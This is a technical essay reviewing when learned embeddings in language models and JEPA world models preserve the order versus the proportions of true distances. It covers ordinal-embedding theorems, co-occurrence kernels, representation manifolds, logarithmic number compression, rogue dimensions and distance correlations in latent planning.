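Bilu and Linial show that for large n, almost no order fits into noticeably fewer than n/2 dimensions. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) construct sets of comparisons of the form "i is closer to j than to k" that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely. If the number of dimensions is a small enough fraction of D, no embedding satisfies much more than half of the comparisons, and random points on a line already satisfy half.

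The same paper gives 3,072 as an example of the number of dimensions in a modern model. The nearly equidistant construction needs only 99 dimensions for a test with 100 cities, and only 20 for Jeong's comparison of 21 emotions. At 3,072 dimensions, most orders of the distances would become impossible only if a test had more than about 6,000 items. Even then, a perfect ρ would not show that the distances keep their proportions, as the half circle illustrates.

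Low dimension also makes the comparisons redundant, so one can work out the rest from some of them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites a result that, for n items in d dimensions, about n·d·log n comparisons are necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction, up to constant and smaller factors. Ignoring those factors, 100 items in a plane need about 900 of the 485,100 possible comparisons of the form "is i closer to j or to k?". In 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 1.4 million, which is more than the total number of comparisons.

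So a ρ of 1 is much stronger evidence that the proportions are right in a two-dimensional latent space than in one with thousands of dimensions, and stronger with 500 items than with 10. The same is true of a two-dimensional projection, provided that nobody used the true positions to choose it. This qualifies the argument for order-based measures in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), which proposes comparing neural networks by how often they agree on which of two distances is longer, and cites the uniqueness theorem in support. The theorem applies "under suitable conditions", as the paper puts it, but a few thousand inputs don't come close to filling a space with hundreds of dimensions.

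A perfect ρ in a high-dimensional space is still informative, because an unrelated embedding would almost never produce the right order by chance. If the true layout is known to be flat and has many items spread over a connected region, the order also contains enough information to reconstruct the layout. Shepard and Kruskal's method, applied to the latent distances in two dimensions, should return something close to the true layout even if the latent distances are almost equal. The four-place example shows a small version of this effect. When the nearly equidistant embeddings are projected onto the direction in which they vary most, A, B, C and D fall at 0, 1, 3.6 and 9.5 in units of the A–B distance. The order is still right, and the proportions are much closer to the true ones than those of the latent distances are. But that direction accounts for only about a third of the variance, and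 the other two thirds make the latent distances nearly equal.

### Spheres and general metric spaces

Many models rescale their embeddings to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, where the Euclidean theorem doesn't apply directly. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove a counterpart for true positions and embeddings on spheres of the same dimension. In the limit of many items, the order of the similarities determines the positions up to rotation and reflection. There is no free scale factor, because the radius is fixed. On an ordinary sphere or a higher-dimensional one, it is enough for the items to fill a small patch. (The theorem sets aside the degenerate case in which the embeddings all shrink to a single point.)

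If the items lie on a circle, the order of their distances determines the ratios between those distances only if the items fill more than half the circle. If they fill exactly half, the model can halve every angle without changing the order. For example, a pair of points 90 degrees apart and a pair 180 degrees apart have straight-line distances in a ratio of 0.71. Halving the angles to 45 and 90 degrees changes the ratio to 0.54.

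Restricting vectors to unit length doesn't remove the problem of dimension, because Bilu and Linial's nearly equidistant vectors all have length 1.

In a general metric space, where distances only have to be symmetric, positive between different points and no longer than a route through a third point, the order of the distances does not determine their proportions. Taking the square root of every distance, for example, gives another valid set of distances in the same order. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (Le Gouic, 2015) shows that if two spaces are geodesic and their distances are in exactly the same order, the distances are proportional. Its definition of geodesic requires a point exactly halfway between any two others. Square-root distances fail this requirement. On a one-kilometre road, they put the ends 1 apart and the middle 0.71 from each end, instead of 0.5. Straight-line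 distances between points on a curved surface usually fail it too, because the halfway point lies off the surface, but distances along the surface can meet it.

Le Gouic also shows how to construct approximate distances from the order of the distances among finitely many items, with an error bound that doesn't depend on dimension. The bound is loose, and is informative only when every point of the space lies within about 0.2% of the space's width from some item.

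### What if ρ is 0.9?

All these theorems assume that the model gets every required comparison right, but real studies rarely report a ρ of 1. If the ranks are related as they would be for two jointly normal variables, a ρ of 0.9 means that about 14% of the comparisons between distances are wrong, or about 1.7 million comparisons for 100 items.

How much this matters depends on which comparisons are wrong. If they mostly involve distances of nearly the same length, the layout can be close to correct. If they all involve a few items, those items may be badly misplaced and the others fine. A single coefficient can't distinguish these cases. For example, exchanging A and B on the four-place road gave a ρ of 0.89, which could be mistaken for the effect of mild noise.

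Random errors tend to average out in low dimensions. In *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, Borg (2020) added ten levels of random error to known two-dimensional layouts of 6 to 100 points, then reconstructed the layouts. Beyond ten points, adding more generally made the fit to the data worse but brought the reconstruction closer to the true layout. But a model's errors may be systematic. It might place all coastal cities too close together, and adding more coastal cities wouldn't correct that.

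Nobody can convert a ρ of 0.9 into a bound on how far off the proportions are without assuming something about the errors. This follows from a result by Arvanitakis and colleagues, who show that for some sets of comparisons, points on a line can satisfy nearly all of them, yet no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an embedding that satisfies much more than half. The result assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven but widely used hypothesis about computational difficulty. It is a worst case, and Borg's layouts were much easier.

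## Why do learned embeddings often keep the order of distances but not their proportions?

A high-dimensional embedding can keep the right order of distances with almost any proportions, but this doesn't explain which proportions training produces. For models trained on text, the best-developed explanation starts from how often words appear near each other. Sentences about Lyon mention Paris far more often than expected by chance, but they may mention Tokyo and Osaka only about as often as expected by chance. A model can learn from these counts which cities are close to Lyon, but they barely distinguish a distant city from a very distant one.

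*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such counts shape embeddings. The saturating distances that gave r = 0.79 on the four-place road follow from this account in a few steps.

### From word counts to distances

1. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the probabilities of the two words separately. The table M records how far each pair departs from chance:

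$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

An entry is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often.

2. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector for each word, approximately factor this table. That is, they find vectors whose inner products match its entries, so $z_i \cdot z_j = M_{ij}$.

3. Suppose that for some group of words, such as months, years or cities, the entry depends only on the true distance d between the two items. Then $M_{ij} = C(d)$ for some function C, called the kernel. March and May would have the same entry as September and November.

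4. Each embedding then has squared length C(0), so the squared latent distance is

$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = 2\,(C(0) - C(d))$$

If C falls steadily as d grows, the latent distances are in the right order. Their proportions are right only if C(0) − C(d) is proportional to d². This can't hold for large d, because every entry of M lies between −2 and 2, so no two embeddings can be more than √8 (about 2.83) apart.

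For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential kernel fits well. Leaving out a constant factor, C(d) = exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly the association fades, and the latent distance is

$$\sqrt{2\,(1 - e^{-d/\sigma})}$$

If σ is 30 years, a gap of 1 year gives a latent distance of 0.26, and a gap of 4 years gives 0.50. At this range, the latent distance grows roughly with the square root of the true distance. A gap of 100 years gives 1.39 and a gap of 200 years gives 1.41, so doubling a long gap adds less than 2% to the latent distance.

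### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation requires M to be positive semi-definite (to have no negative eigenvalues), because otherwise no set of vectors has these inner products. The embeddings also need at least as many dimensions as the rank of M. With fewer, they keep only the components with the largest eigenvalues.

Real text violates the first assumption. Karkada and colleagues computed M from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The inner products of the embeddings then match a related table, with every negative eigenvalue made positive. For months and years, the entries of that table also depend mainly on the interval, so the formula for latent distance still holds, but with a different C. The researchers' predictions were accurate for the relative sizes of the components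 but usually wrong about the overall scale, which affects neither correlation coefficient.

The fit also fails at a distance of zero, where each month is compared with itself. If the true C(0) differs from the fitted one by κ, every squared distance between two different months changes by 2κ. This shift keeps the distances in the same order but changes their ratios, so the exponential curve predicts their order better than their exact proportions.

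In the Wikipedia embeddings, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve, much as the derivation predicts. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a language model, shows similar shapes. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components of three kinds of embedding resemble those from a kernel with σ = 20, with distance in degrees of latitude and longitude. The researchers chose that value by eye. Taken literally, it would make two states 40 degrees apart only three times as far apart in the embedding as two states 2 degrees apart, instead of twenty times.

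These comparisons concern the leading components and the tables of inner products; the full hidden layers are messier. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations even though they are a century or more apart. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's first component because it mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from shorter ones. These effects can disturb the order of the distances as well as their proportions.

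The kernel can come from the items' co-occurrences with other words, not only with each other. When all co-occurrences between months were reset to the chance level, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and many other words are seasonal too, so they supply the missing information. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not restore the order.

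### Distance along a curve

Latent distances have a ceiling, so a long timeline has to bend to fit. The years then lie on a curve, and the straight-line distance between two of them is measured across the bend. The along-manifold distance is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked when this distance is proportional to the true one.

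They treat a feature, such as colour or date, as a metric space of possible values. Hues lie on a circle, for example, and dates on a ring of 365 days. Their main hypothesis covers only items that are close together. It holds that the cosine similarity of two embeddings equals g(d²), where g is a function with a continuous second derivative that slopes downwards at zero. For vectors of length 1, the squared latent distance between neighbours is then

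$$2\,(1 - g(d^2)) \approx -2\,g'(0)\,d^2$$

which makes the latent distance itself proportional to d. To extend this to a long path, divide it into n equal steps. The error in each step shrinks with the square of its length, so the n errors together shrink as 1/n. In the limit,

$$\text{latent length} = \sqrt{-2\,g'(0)} \times \text{true length}$$

However sharply the curve bends, then, the path along it keeps the true proportions.

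Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years from 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. To estimate the distance between two points along the curve, they linked each embedding to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. The years' estimated distances from 1900 had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the calendar and a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

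The gaps between recent years were stretched relative to the calendar, though. The researchers therefore replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, distances along the manifold and true distances had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Chatterjee's coefficient, which approaches 1 when one quantity is an exact function of the other, was 0.84 for cosine similarity and squared true distance. For dates, with the ordinary calendar distance around the year, the Pearson correlation was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

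The log scale fits the hundred years well, but the researchers adopted it after plain years had failed, so the 0.99 describes this curve rather than confirming a prediction. It also doesn't test whether the line passes through zero. The estimates also depend on the links, since one false link between distant parts of a curve can shorten many routes. Modell and colleagues say they often had to prune links by hand to get reasonable distances.

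### The order of items and the order of pairs

The Spearman correlation above 0.99 for the years compares two lists of 100 entries, the years and their positions along the curve. The usual test for distance structure instead compares 4,950 pairwise distances. If the pairwise distances on a line are all in the right order, the items are too, but the items can be in the right order even when the distances are not.

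Spacing GPT-2's years along a straight line by log(2019 − year) keeps them in perfect order but distorts the proportions of the distances between them. The 30 years from 1960 to 1990 cover a distance of 0.710, slightly more than the 0.702 covered by the 60 years from 1900 to 1960. The last one-year step of the century is almost six times as long as the first. Even so, the distances between all pairs of years on this line have a Pearson correlation of about 0.93 with the gaps in years.

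The exponential kernel gives a ten-year gap the same distance wherever it falls, so it can preserve the order of the pairs while compressing the differences between their distances. A log scale can change even the order, because the length of a ten-year gap depends on the decade.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The theorem about curves applies only when the cosine similarity is a smooth function of d², and the exponential kernel is not smooth in d². At short range it makes latent distance proportional to √d rather than d, so each small step along the curve is almost at right angles to the one before. If a stretch of true length D is cut into n short steps, each has a latent length of about √(2D/(nσ)). Their total length is about √(2Dn/σ), which grows without limit as the steps get smaller, so the curve has no finite length for the theorem to describe.

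Keeping only a few components removes the problem. For items evenly spaced around a ring, such as months, Karkada and colleagues show that the components come in pairs of a cosine wave and a sine wave. With the year scaled to run from −1 to 1, the nth pair has wavenumber $k_n = \pi n$ (the number of cycles it completes, times π) and amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

up to a factor that all pairs share. Its contribution to the squared latent distance is $2a_n^2(1 - \cos k_n d)$, or roughly $a_n^2 k_n^2 d^2$ when d is small. Any finite number of these terms gives a smooth function of d², so the theorem applies, and distances along the ring are exactly proportional to true distances. But $a_n^2 k_n^2$ approaches 2/σ instead of zero as n grows. Every additional pair of waves therefore lengthens the curve, and the √d behaviour appears once there are infinitely many.

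Suppose that σ is three months. The table gives latent distances as multiples of the one-month distance.

| Months apart | One pair of waves, straight line | All components, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 3.35 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 3.86 | 1.65 |
| r | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ρ | 1 | 1 |

With one pair of waves, the months lie on a circle, and the remaining distortion comes from measuring distance in a straight line rather than around the circle. With all components, months half a year apart are only 1.65 times as far from each other as neighbouring months, yet r is still 0.93.

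Modell and colleagues projected the text embeddings, which have 3,072 dimensions, onto the first few principal components, and extracted the years from GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts. They report that a low-dimensional projection tends to be necessary to recover the correct proportions. They doubt that the discarded components are noise, because these often show clear structure. We would expect this if the full embeddings followed something like an exponential kernel and the projections smoothed it. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

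Distances along the curve can correlate highly with the number of days whether the kernel is smooth or exponential. Suppose that latent distance is proportional to √d, where d is the number of days between two dates, and that each date is linked to its five neighbours on either side. The shortest route takes jumps of five days, because one link of √5 is shorter than five links of 1, so its total length still grows nearly in proportion to the number of days. Comparing items one step apart with items two steps apart is more informative. The second distance should be close to twice the first under a smooth kernel, and no more than about 1.41 times the first under an exponential kernel.

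Using only a few components doesn't guarantee exact proportions on a timeline with two ends, either. If σ is a quarter of the timeline's length, the curve made by the first two components covers about 1.75 times as much latent distance per year in its fastest stretches as at the ends. This distortion affects both halves of the timeline equally, so it can't explain why GPT-2 stretches only the recent years.

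### Numbers on a logarithmic scale

Language models distort numbers much as GPT-2 distorts years, but with numbers, the small values are spaced farther apart. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden states from six language models for numbers grouped around powers of ten, then projected them onto the direction in which they varied most. The positions had a Spearman correlation with the numbers of between 0.93 and 0.97 in five of the models, and 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured the factor by which the distance between neighboring powers of ten grows from one pair to the next. This factor would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically. It ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across the six models, so they compressed large numbers about as much as a logarithm does, and some compressed them more.

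Part of this may reflect the length of the numbers rather than their size. When numbers are grouped near successive powers of ten, each group has one more digit than the last, and a number's digit count is roughly its logarithm. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used strings of random letters of matching lengths. These scored 0.11 in GPT-2 Large but 0.89 in Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, close to the scores for numbers in those two models.

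*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested pairwise distances instead of positions, using the 325 pairs formed by 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where the pattern was clearest, latent distances had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. The number of digits explained 8–15% of the variation in latent distances, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm. Cacioli notes that other smooth forms of compression would produce similar correlations, so the result doesn't show that the compression is specifically logarithmic.

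A logarithmic scale can produce such a gap. It spaces the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 100 to 1,000, though the true differences are 9 and 900. The numbers stay in the right order, but comparing their six pairwise distances with the true differences gives a ρ of 0.77 and an r of 0.51. Anyone who saw only those coefficients might conclude that the model represented the numbers roughly, even if it had placed them exactly on a logarithmic scale.

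One proposed cause is the frequency of numbers in text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of whole numbers up to 1,000 falls as a power of their size, with an exponent of 0.77. Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, holds that a system with limited capacity should give more room to more frequent values, and under roughly this distribution the best scale is close to logarithmic. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since the study didn't train models on text with a different distribution. GPT-2 may stretch the distances between recent years for the same reason if its training text mentions those years more often, although that is untested here.

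Linear probes, which are linear regressions trained to read a quantity from embeddings, can miss this kind of compression. When AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with a projection fitted to the numbers, the growth factor rose in all six models, reaching nearly 15 in Mistral 7B. The fitting partly undid the compression they wanted to measure. Karkada and colleagues show that, for years and places, a probe can add up the waves in the embeddings to approximate a straight line. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the distances between embeddings are heavily distorted.

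Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that the input embeddings of numbers, before any further layer has processed them, follow sine waves that are nearly the same across model families. These waves are compatible with an ordered line, since the co-occurrence account predicts them for any evenly spaced sequence. Whether the distances keep their order depends on which waves are strongest. Slow waves keep nearby numbers closer together than distant ones, but a strong wave that repeats every ten numbers would put 10 closer to 20 than to 15, and the latent distances would then lose their order as well as their proportions.

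## How much does the result depend on which distance is measured?

Even for two cities, there is a choice of true distance. The great-circle distance follows the Earth's surface, and the chord is the straight line through the globe. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d the great-circle distance, then

$$\text{chord} = 2R \sin\frac{d}{2R}$$

For cities 1,000 km apart, the straight-line chord is 999 km. For opposite points on the globe, it is 12,742 km, compared with 20,015 km along the surface. The chord always grows with the great-circle distance, so ranking pairs of cities by either distance gives the same order and the same Spearman's ρ. Pearson's r changes, but usually not by much. For points scattered evenly over the globe, the two distances have an r of 0.98 with each other. A model that stored the exact position of every city on a three-dimensional globe would therefore have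 an r of 1 with chords and 0.98 with great-circle distances.

Measuring distance in degrees, as if latitude and longitude formed a flat grid, can also change the order of the distances. Ten degrees of longitude span about 1,112 km at the equator but only 556 km at 60° north. Two places on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are 222 km apart, but 358 degrees apart on the grid. Karkada and colleagues used degrees for the contiguous US states, where the problem is milder. There, a degree of longitude is only about a quarter shorter at the Canadian border than at the southern tip of Florida.

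Travel time can change the order even more. On the road with A at kilometre 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7, suppose A–B takes 5 minutes, B–C takes 4, and C–D, a motorway, takes 2. C–D is then the shortest of the six trips by time but only the fourth shortest by distance. Times and distances have an r of 0.50 and a ρ of 0.49, so a model that had learned the travel times perfectly would look mediocre if tested on kilometres.

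### The choice of latent distance

Squaring every latent distance leaves ρ unchanged but can raise or lower r. If latent distances are the square roots of the true ones, squaring the latent distances raises r from 0.99 to 1. For the saturating distances that gave r = 0.79, squaring both the latent and the true distances lowers r to 0.67, because it gives the most distant pairs more weight.

Many studies of language models use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1,

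$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(z_i, z_j))$$

so cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance and gives the same order, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) also notes. Switching between the two then has the same effect as squaring.

When vectors differ in length, the result can depend heavily on whether the distance is Euclidean or cosine. The embeddings of the four places in the first example were (2, 1), (5, 5), (11, 13) and (23, 29), and their Euclidean distances were exactly proportional to the true distances. With cosine distance, the same embeddings give an r of 0.19 and a ρ of 0.26. Measured from the origin, C and D are less than 2 degrees apart, while A and B, which are much closer together on the road, are 18 degrees apart.

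Centring the embeddings, by subtracting their mean from each one, does not change Euclidean distances. It does change cosine distances, because it moves the origin to the middle of the road. A and B now lie in one direction from the origin and C and D in the opposite one, so the cosine distance is 0 within each pair and 2 between the pairs. This raises r to 0.45, but the cosine distances now show only which side of the middle each place is on.

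A third adjustment is to standardise the embeddings by centring them and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. This can change the order of Euclidean distances too. It gives every dimension the same average influence, which helps if a few dimensions would otherwise dominate, but it also amplifies dimensions that contain only noise.

### A few dimensions can supply most of the distance

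A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension, so one dimension with very large differences can outweigh hundreds of others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models with 768 dimensions each. They measured distances between random pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia, removed the dimensions with the highest variance, and measured again. In XLNet's final layer, removing one dimension reduced the squared correlation between the old and new distances to 0.03. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing one dimension left the squared correlation at 0.99, but removing three reduced it to 0.002.

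A dimension can have a large average value without varying much. The large average brings the cosine similarity of every pair closer to 1 but doesn't affect Euclidean distances, and centring removes it. A dimension with a large variance distorts both measures, even after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring improved most of the models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity.

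The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token in the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the distances in those layers mostly reflected something the models barely used. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) instead describes outlier dimensions as a useful heuristic by which language models favour frequent tokens. If this is right, removing them discards something useful to the model, but keeping them could mean that a test on city names partly measures how common the names are.

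Switching from Pearson's r to Spearman's ρ doesn't solve this problem, because ρ ranks distances that the rogue dimension has already determined. Timkey and van Schijndel instead ranked the entries within each vector before comparing vectors, so an extreme entry could count only as the highest or lowest of 768. This brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in every layer of every model, although standardising the dimensions often worked better.

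Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined when such corrections are worthwhile by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with similarity scores or labels. In ten encoders, no single dimension accounted for more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative to cosine similarity improved the Spearman correlation with the scores by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the average improvement was 0.055, mostly from measures that rank the entries or add up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Across all 19 encoders, the largest dimension's share of the variance correlated strongly with the improvement (Pearson correlation 0.95). Scaling the vectors to length 1 barely affected this result, but removing the dominant directions nearly eliminated the advantage of the alternatives.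 Parupudi acknowledges that this also removes whatever else those directions encode.

Anyone who reports a distance correlation for a language model can compute the same share in a few lines of code. If variance were spread evenly across a 768-dimensional embedding, each dimension's share would be 0.13%.

### Decodable positions that barely affect distance

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which the embedding contains the information of interest but that information has little influence on distance. They worked with world models, networks that predict how actions will change a scene. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, and a predictor computes the next embedding from the current one and an action. To reach a goal, a planner tries many action sequences in the model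 and looks for one whose final embedding is close to that of a goal image.

They compared two such models. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its encoder from scratch, with a regularizer that pushes the embeddings to spread out equally in all directions. DINO-WM uses features from DINOv2, an existing vision model. The five simulated tasks were Push-T (pushing a block to a given position and angle), Reacher (moving an arm with two joints), Cube (moving a cube with a gripper), and the navigation tasks Two-Room and PointMaze. For each task, the true distance was the squared Euclidean distance between lists of standardised state variables. In Push-T, these variables were the coordinates of the block and the pusher, along with the sine and cosine of the block's angle.

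Across the five tasks, the Spearman correlation between LeWM's latent distances and the true distances ranged from 0.00 to 0.52. DINO-WM had higher correlations on every task except PointMaze. Yet linear probes on LeWM's embeddings explained on average 92% of the variance in Push-T's state variables, and more than 99% in Reacher, Two-Room and PointMaze. In Cube, the average was only 81%, and one component of the gripper's rotation was not linearly decodable at all.

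To explain the gap, Hu and colleagues define the metric leverage of a direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings. Let $c_j$ and $c_j'$ be the positions of the two embeddings along principal direction j, and $\lambda_j$ the variance in that direction. Since the variance of a difference between independent values is the sum of their variances,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c_j - c_j')^2\right] = 2\lambda_j$$

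A probe can multiply a weak direction by any factor, whereas Euclidean distance uses every direction at its actual scale. The paper's Proposition 4.1 shows that if the embedding has more dimensions than the state, there is always an embedding from which a linear decoder recovers the state exactly, even though the Pearson correlation between squared latent and squared true distances can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

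Two coordinates are enough to see why. Let q be the position of an object on a line and u something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the background. Both are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The model represents each scene as z = (u, αq), where α is a small positive number. Dividing the second coordinate by α recovers q exactly. The squared latent distance between two scenes is

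$$(u - u')^2 + \alpha^2 (q - q')^2$$

and its Pearson correlation with the squared true distance (q − q′)² is

$$r = \frac{\alpha^2}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^4}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 0.71 when α = 1, 0.24 when α = 0.5, and 0.01 when α = 0.1. A probe would score perfectly in all three cases. Spearman's ρ also approaches zero as α shrinks, because the distances then depend almost entirely on u.

The correlation can be low even when the state isn't in a weak direction. If all D dimensions of an embedding are independent and have the same variance, and s of them hold the state, the formula in the proof gives r = √(s/D). LeWM's embeddings have 192 dimensions, so six state variables would give an r of 0.18. A regularizer that pushes towards equal variance may therefore produce low distance correlations by itself. This can't fully explain LeWM's results, because the same formula predicts only 0.10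 for the two position coordinates in Two-Room and PointMaze, where LeWM's ρ was 0.41 and 0.52.

### Training on the correlation itself

Hu and colleagues then added a distance correlation to LeWM's training objective, and called the resulting method SCALE. At each training step, they sample 4,096 pairs of images, half from within the same short clip and half from different recordings, and add the loss

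$$L = 1 - r\left(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2,\; \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2\right)$$

with a weight of 0.1. Training therefore maximises Pearson's r between squared distances, which doesn't require them to be proportional.

As a control, they trained a version called Aux on the same state variables, but with an extra network that had to predict them from the embedding. If SCALE helped only by making the state easier to decode, Aux should have helped just as much. The table shows ρ on new pairs of images and the planner's success rate with iCEM, one of two search methods they tested. The success rates are averages over five search budgets and two training runs.

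| Task | LeWM | SCALE | Aux | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.77; 68.3% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.70; 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.53; 81.4% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.46; 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.56; 70.8% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.46; 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.77; 92.7% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.85; 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.80; 83.4% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.50; 90.4% |

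Aux made the state highly decodable, with 98% of the variance explained on average in Push-T and 99% in Cube, but it barely changed the distance correlations. This is good evidence that decodability and distance correlation are separate in practice as well as in theory. SCALE's high correlations are less surprising because it was trained to produce them.

The planning results are harder to interpret. SCALE beat LeWM on all five tasks with both search methods, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with iCEM and by 0.3 to 11.7 with CEM. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between sets of test episodes, but SCALE was ahead in all ten comparisons. Aux beat LeWM in seven of the ten and did slightly better than SCALE on Push-T, even though its ρ there was only 0.18. So better distances helped, but they weren't the only way to improve planning.

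Comparing different kinds of model by ρ is even riskier. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded less often than LeWM, although its ρ was more than five times as high. Hu and colleagues found that DINO-WM's predictions of future embeddings were about eight times less accurate than LeWM's there, after adjusting for scale. The planner compares predicted embeddings, so accurate distances between embeddings of real images are of limited use when the predictions are poor.

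Giving the correlation loss more weight doesn't always improve results. In a single training run on PointMaze, the success rate was 80.2% without the loss, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with 0.1 and 75.2% with 1.0.

### Which order does a planner need?

A planner compares candidate plans for one goal at a time. It chooses the best candidate as long as the plan that ends closest to the goal has the smallest latent distance. Distances to different goals don't need to be comparable, and the points in the Shepard diagram don't need to fall on a straight line.

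A correlation pooled over all pairs can therefore be negative when the planner chooses the best plan for every goal, and positive when it chooses the worst. Suppose three plans end 1, 2 and 3 units from one goal, with latent distances of 11, 12 and 13, and three others end 4, 5 and 6 units from a second goal, with latent distances of 1, 2 and 3. The planner chooses the best plan for each goal, but Spearman's ρ over all six pairs of distances is −0.54. If the latent distances are instead 3, 2 and 1 for the first goal and 6, 5 and 4 for the second, the planner chooses the worst plan both times, and ρ is 0.54.

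Hu and colleagues prove a bound for the case of a single goal, using Pearson's r between the squared latent and squared true distances of M candidates. If the model predicts the final embeddings perfectly, the chosen plan's squared true distance exceeds the best available one by at most

$$2 s_q \sqrt{M(1 - r)}$$

where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' squared true distances. The bound is reassuring only when r is extremely high. With 300 candidates, r must be at least 0.9992 to guarantee an excess of no more than one standard deviation. The planner often does much better than this worst case, but an r of 0.9 guarantees almost nothing about a single choice.

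In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) computed a Spearman correlation for each of 30 combinations of start and goal in Push-T. For each combination, they sampled 64 random plans, ran them in both the model and the simulator, and correlated the latent and true distances to that goal. They chose Spearman because the planner uses only the order of the candidate plans.

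The average correlation was 0.28 for LeWM. When Wang and colleagues also trained the model to infer which action connects two successive embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.42 and success rose from 49% to 64%. Adding a loss for predicting actions from the current and goal embeddings raised success to 93% but left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.41. Probe scores for these models differed by no more than 0.03. The correlation therefore increased with the first improvement in success, when probe scores barely changed, but not with the second, larger improvement. Each version was trained only once for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

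They also measured the correlation during the search, which repeatedly draws new plans similar to the best ones so far. For their best model, it was 0.54 among the initial random plans, 0.25 halfway through, and −0.01 among the final 30. Restricting the range lowers any correlation. If all 30 plans end near the goal, the differences between them are small and easily hidden by the model's errors. The planner's choice among them may also matter little, since the model still succeeded in 93% of episodes.

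### What should count as the true state?

In a simulator, researchers must also choose how to combine positions, angles and velocities into a single true distance. Wang and colleagues used the unweighted Euclidean distance over all seven Push-T variables. Their success rule allows a position error of up to 20 units but an angle error of only π/9, or about 0.35 radians. In the unweighted distance, an angle error of 0.35 radians counts the same as a position error of 0.35 units, so a model could score well while largely ignoring the angle, which the task requires it to get right. Hu and colleagues avoid this by standardising each variable, which also weights the variables, but more evenly.

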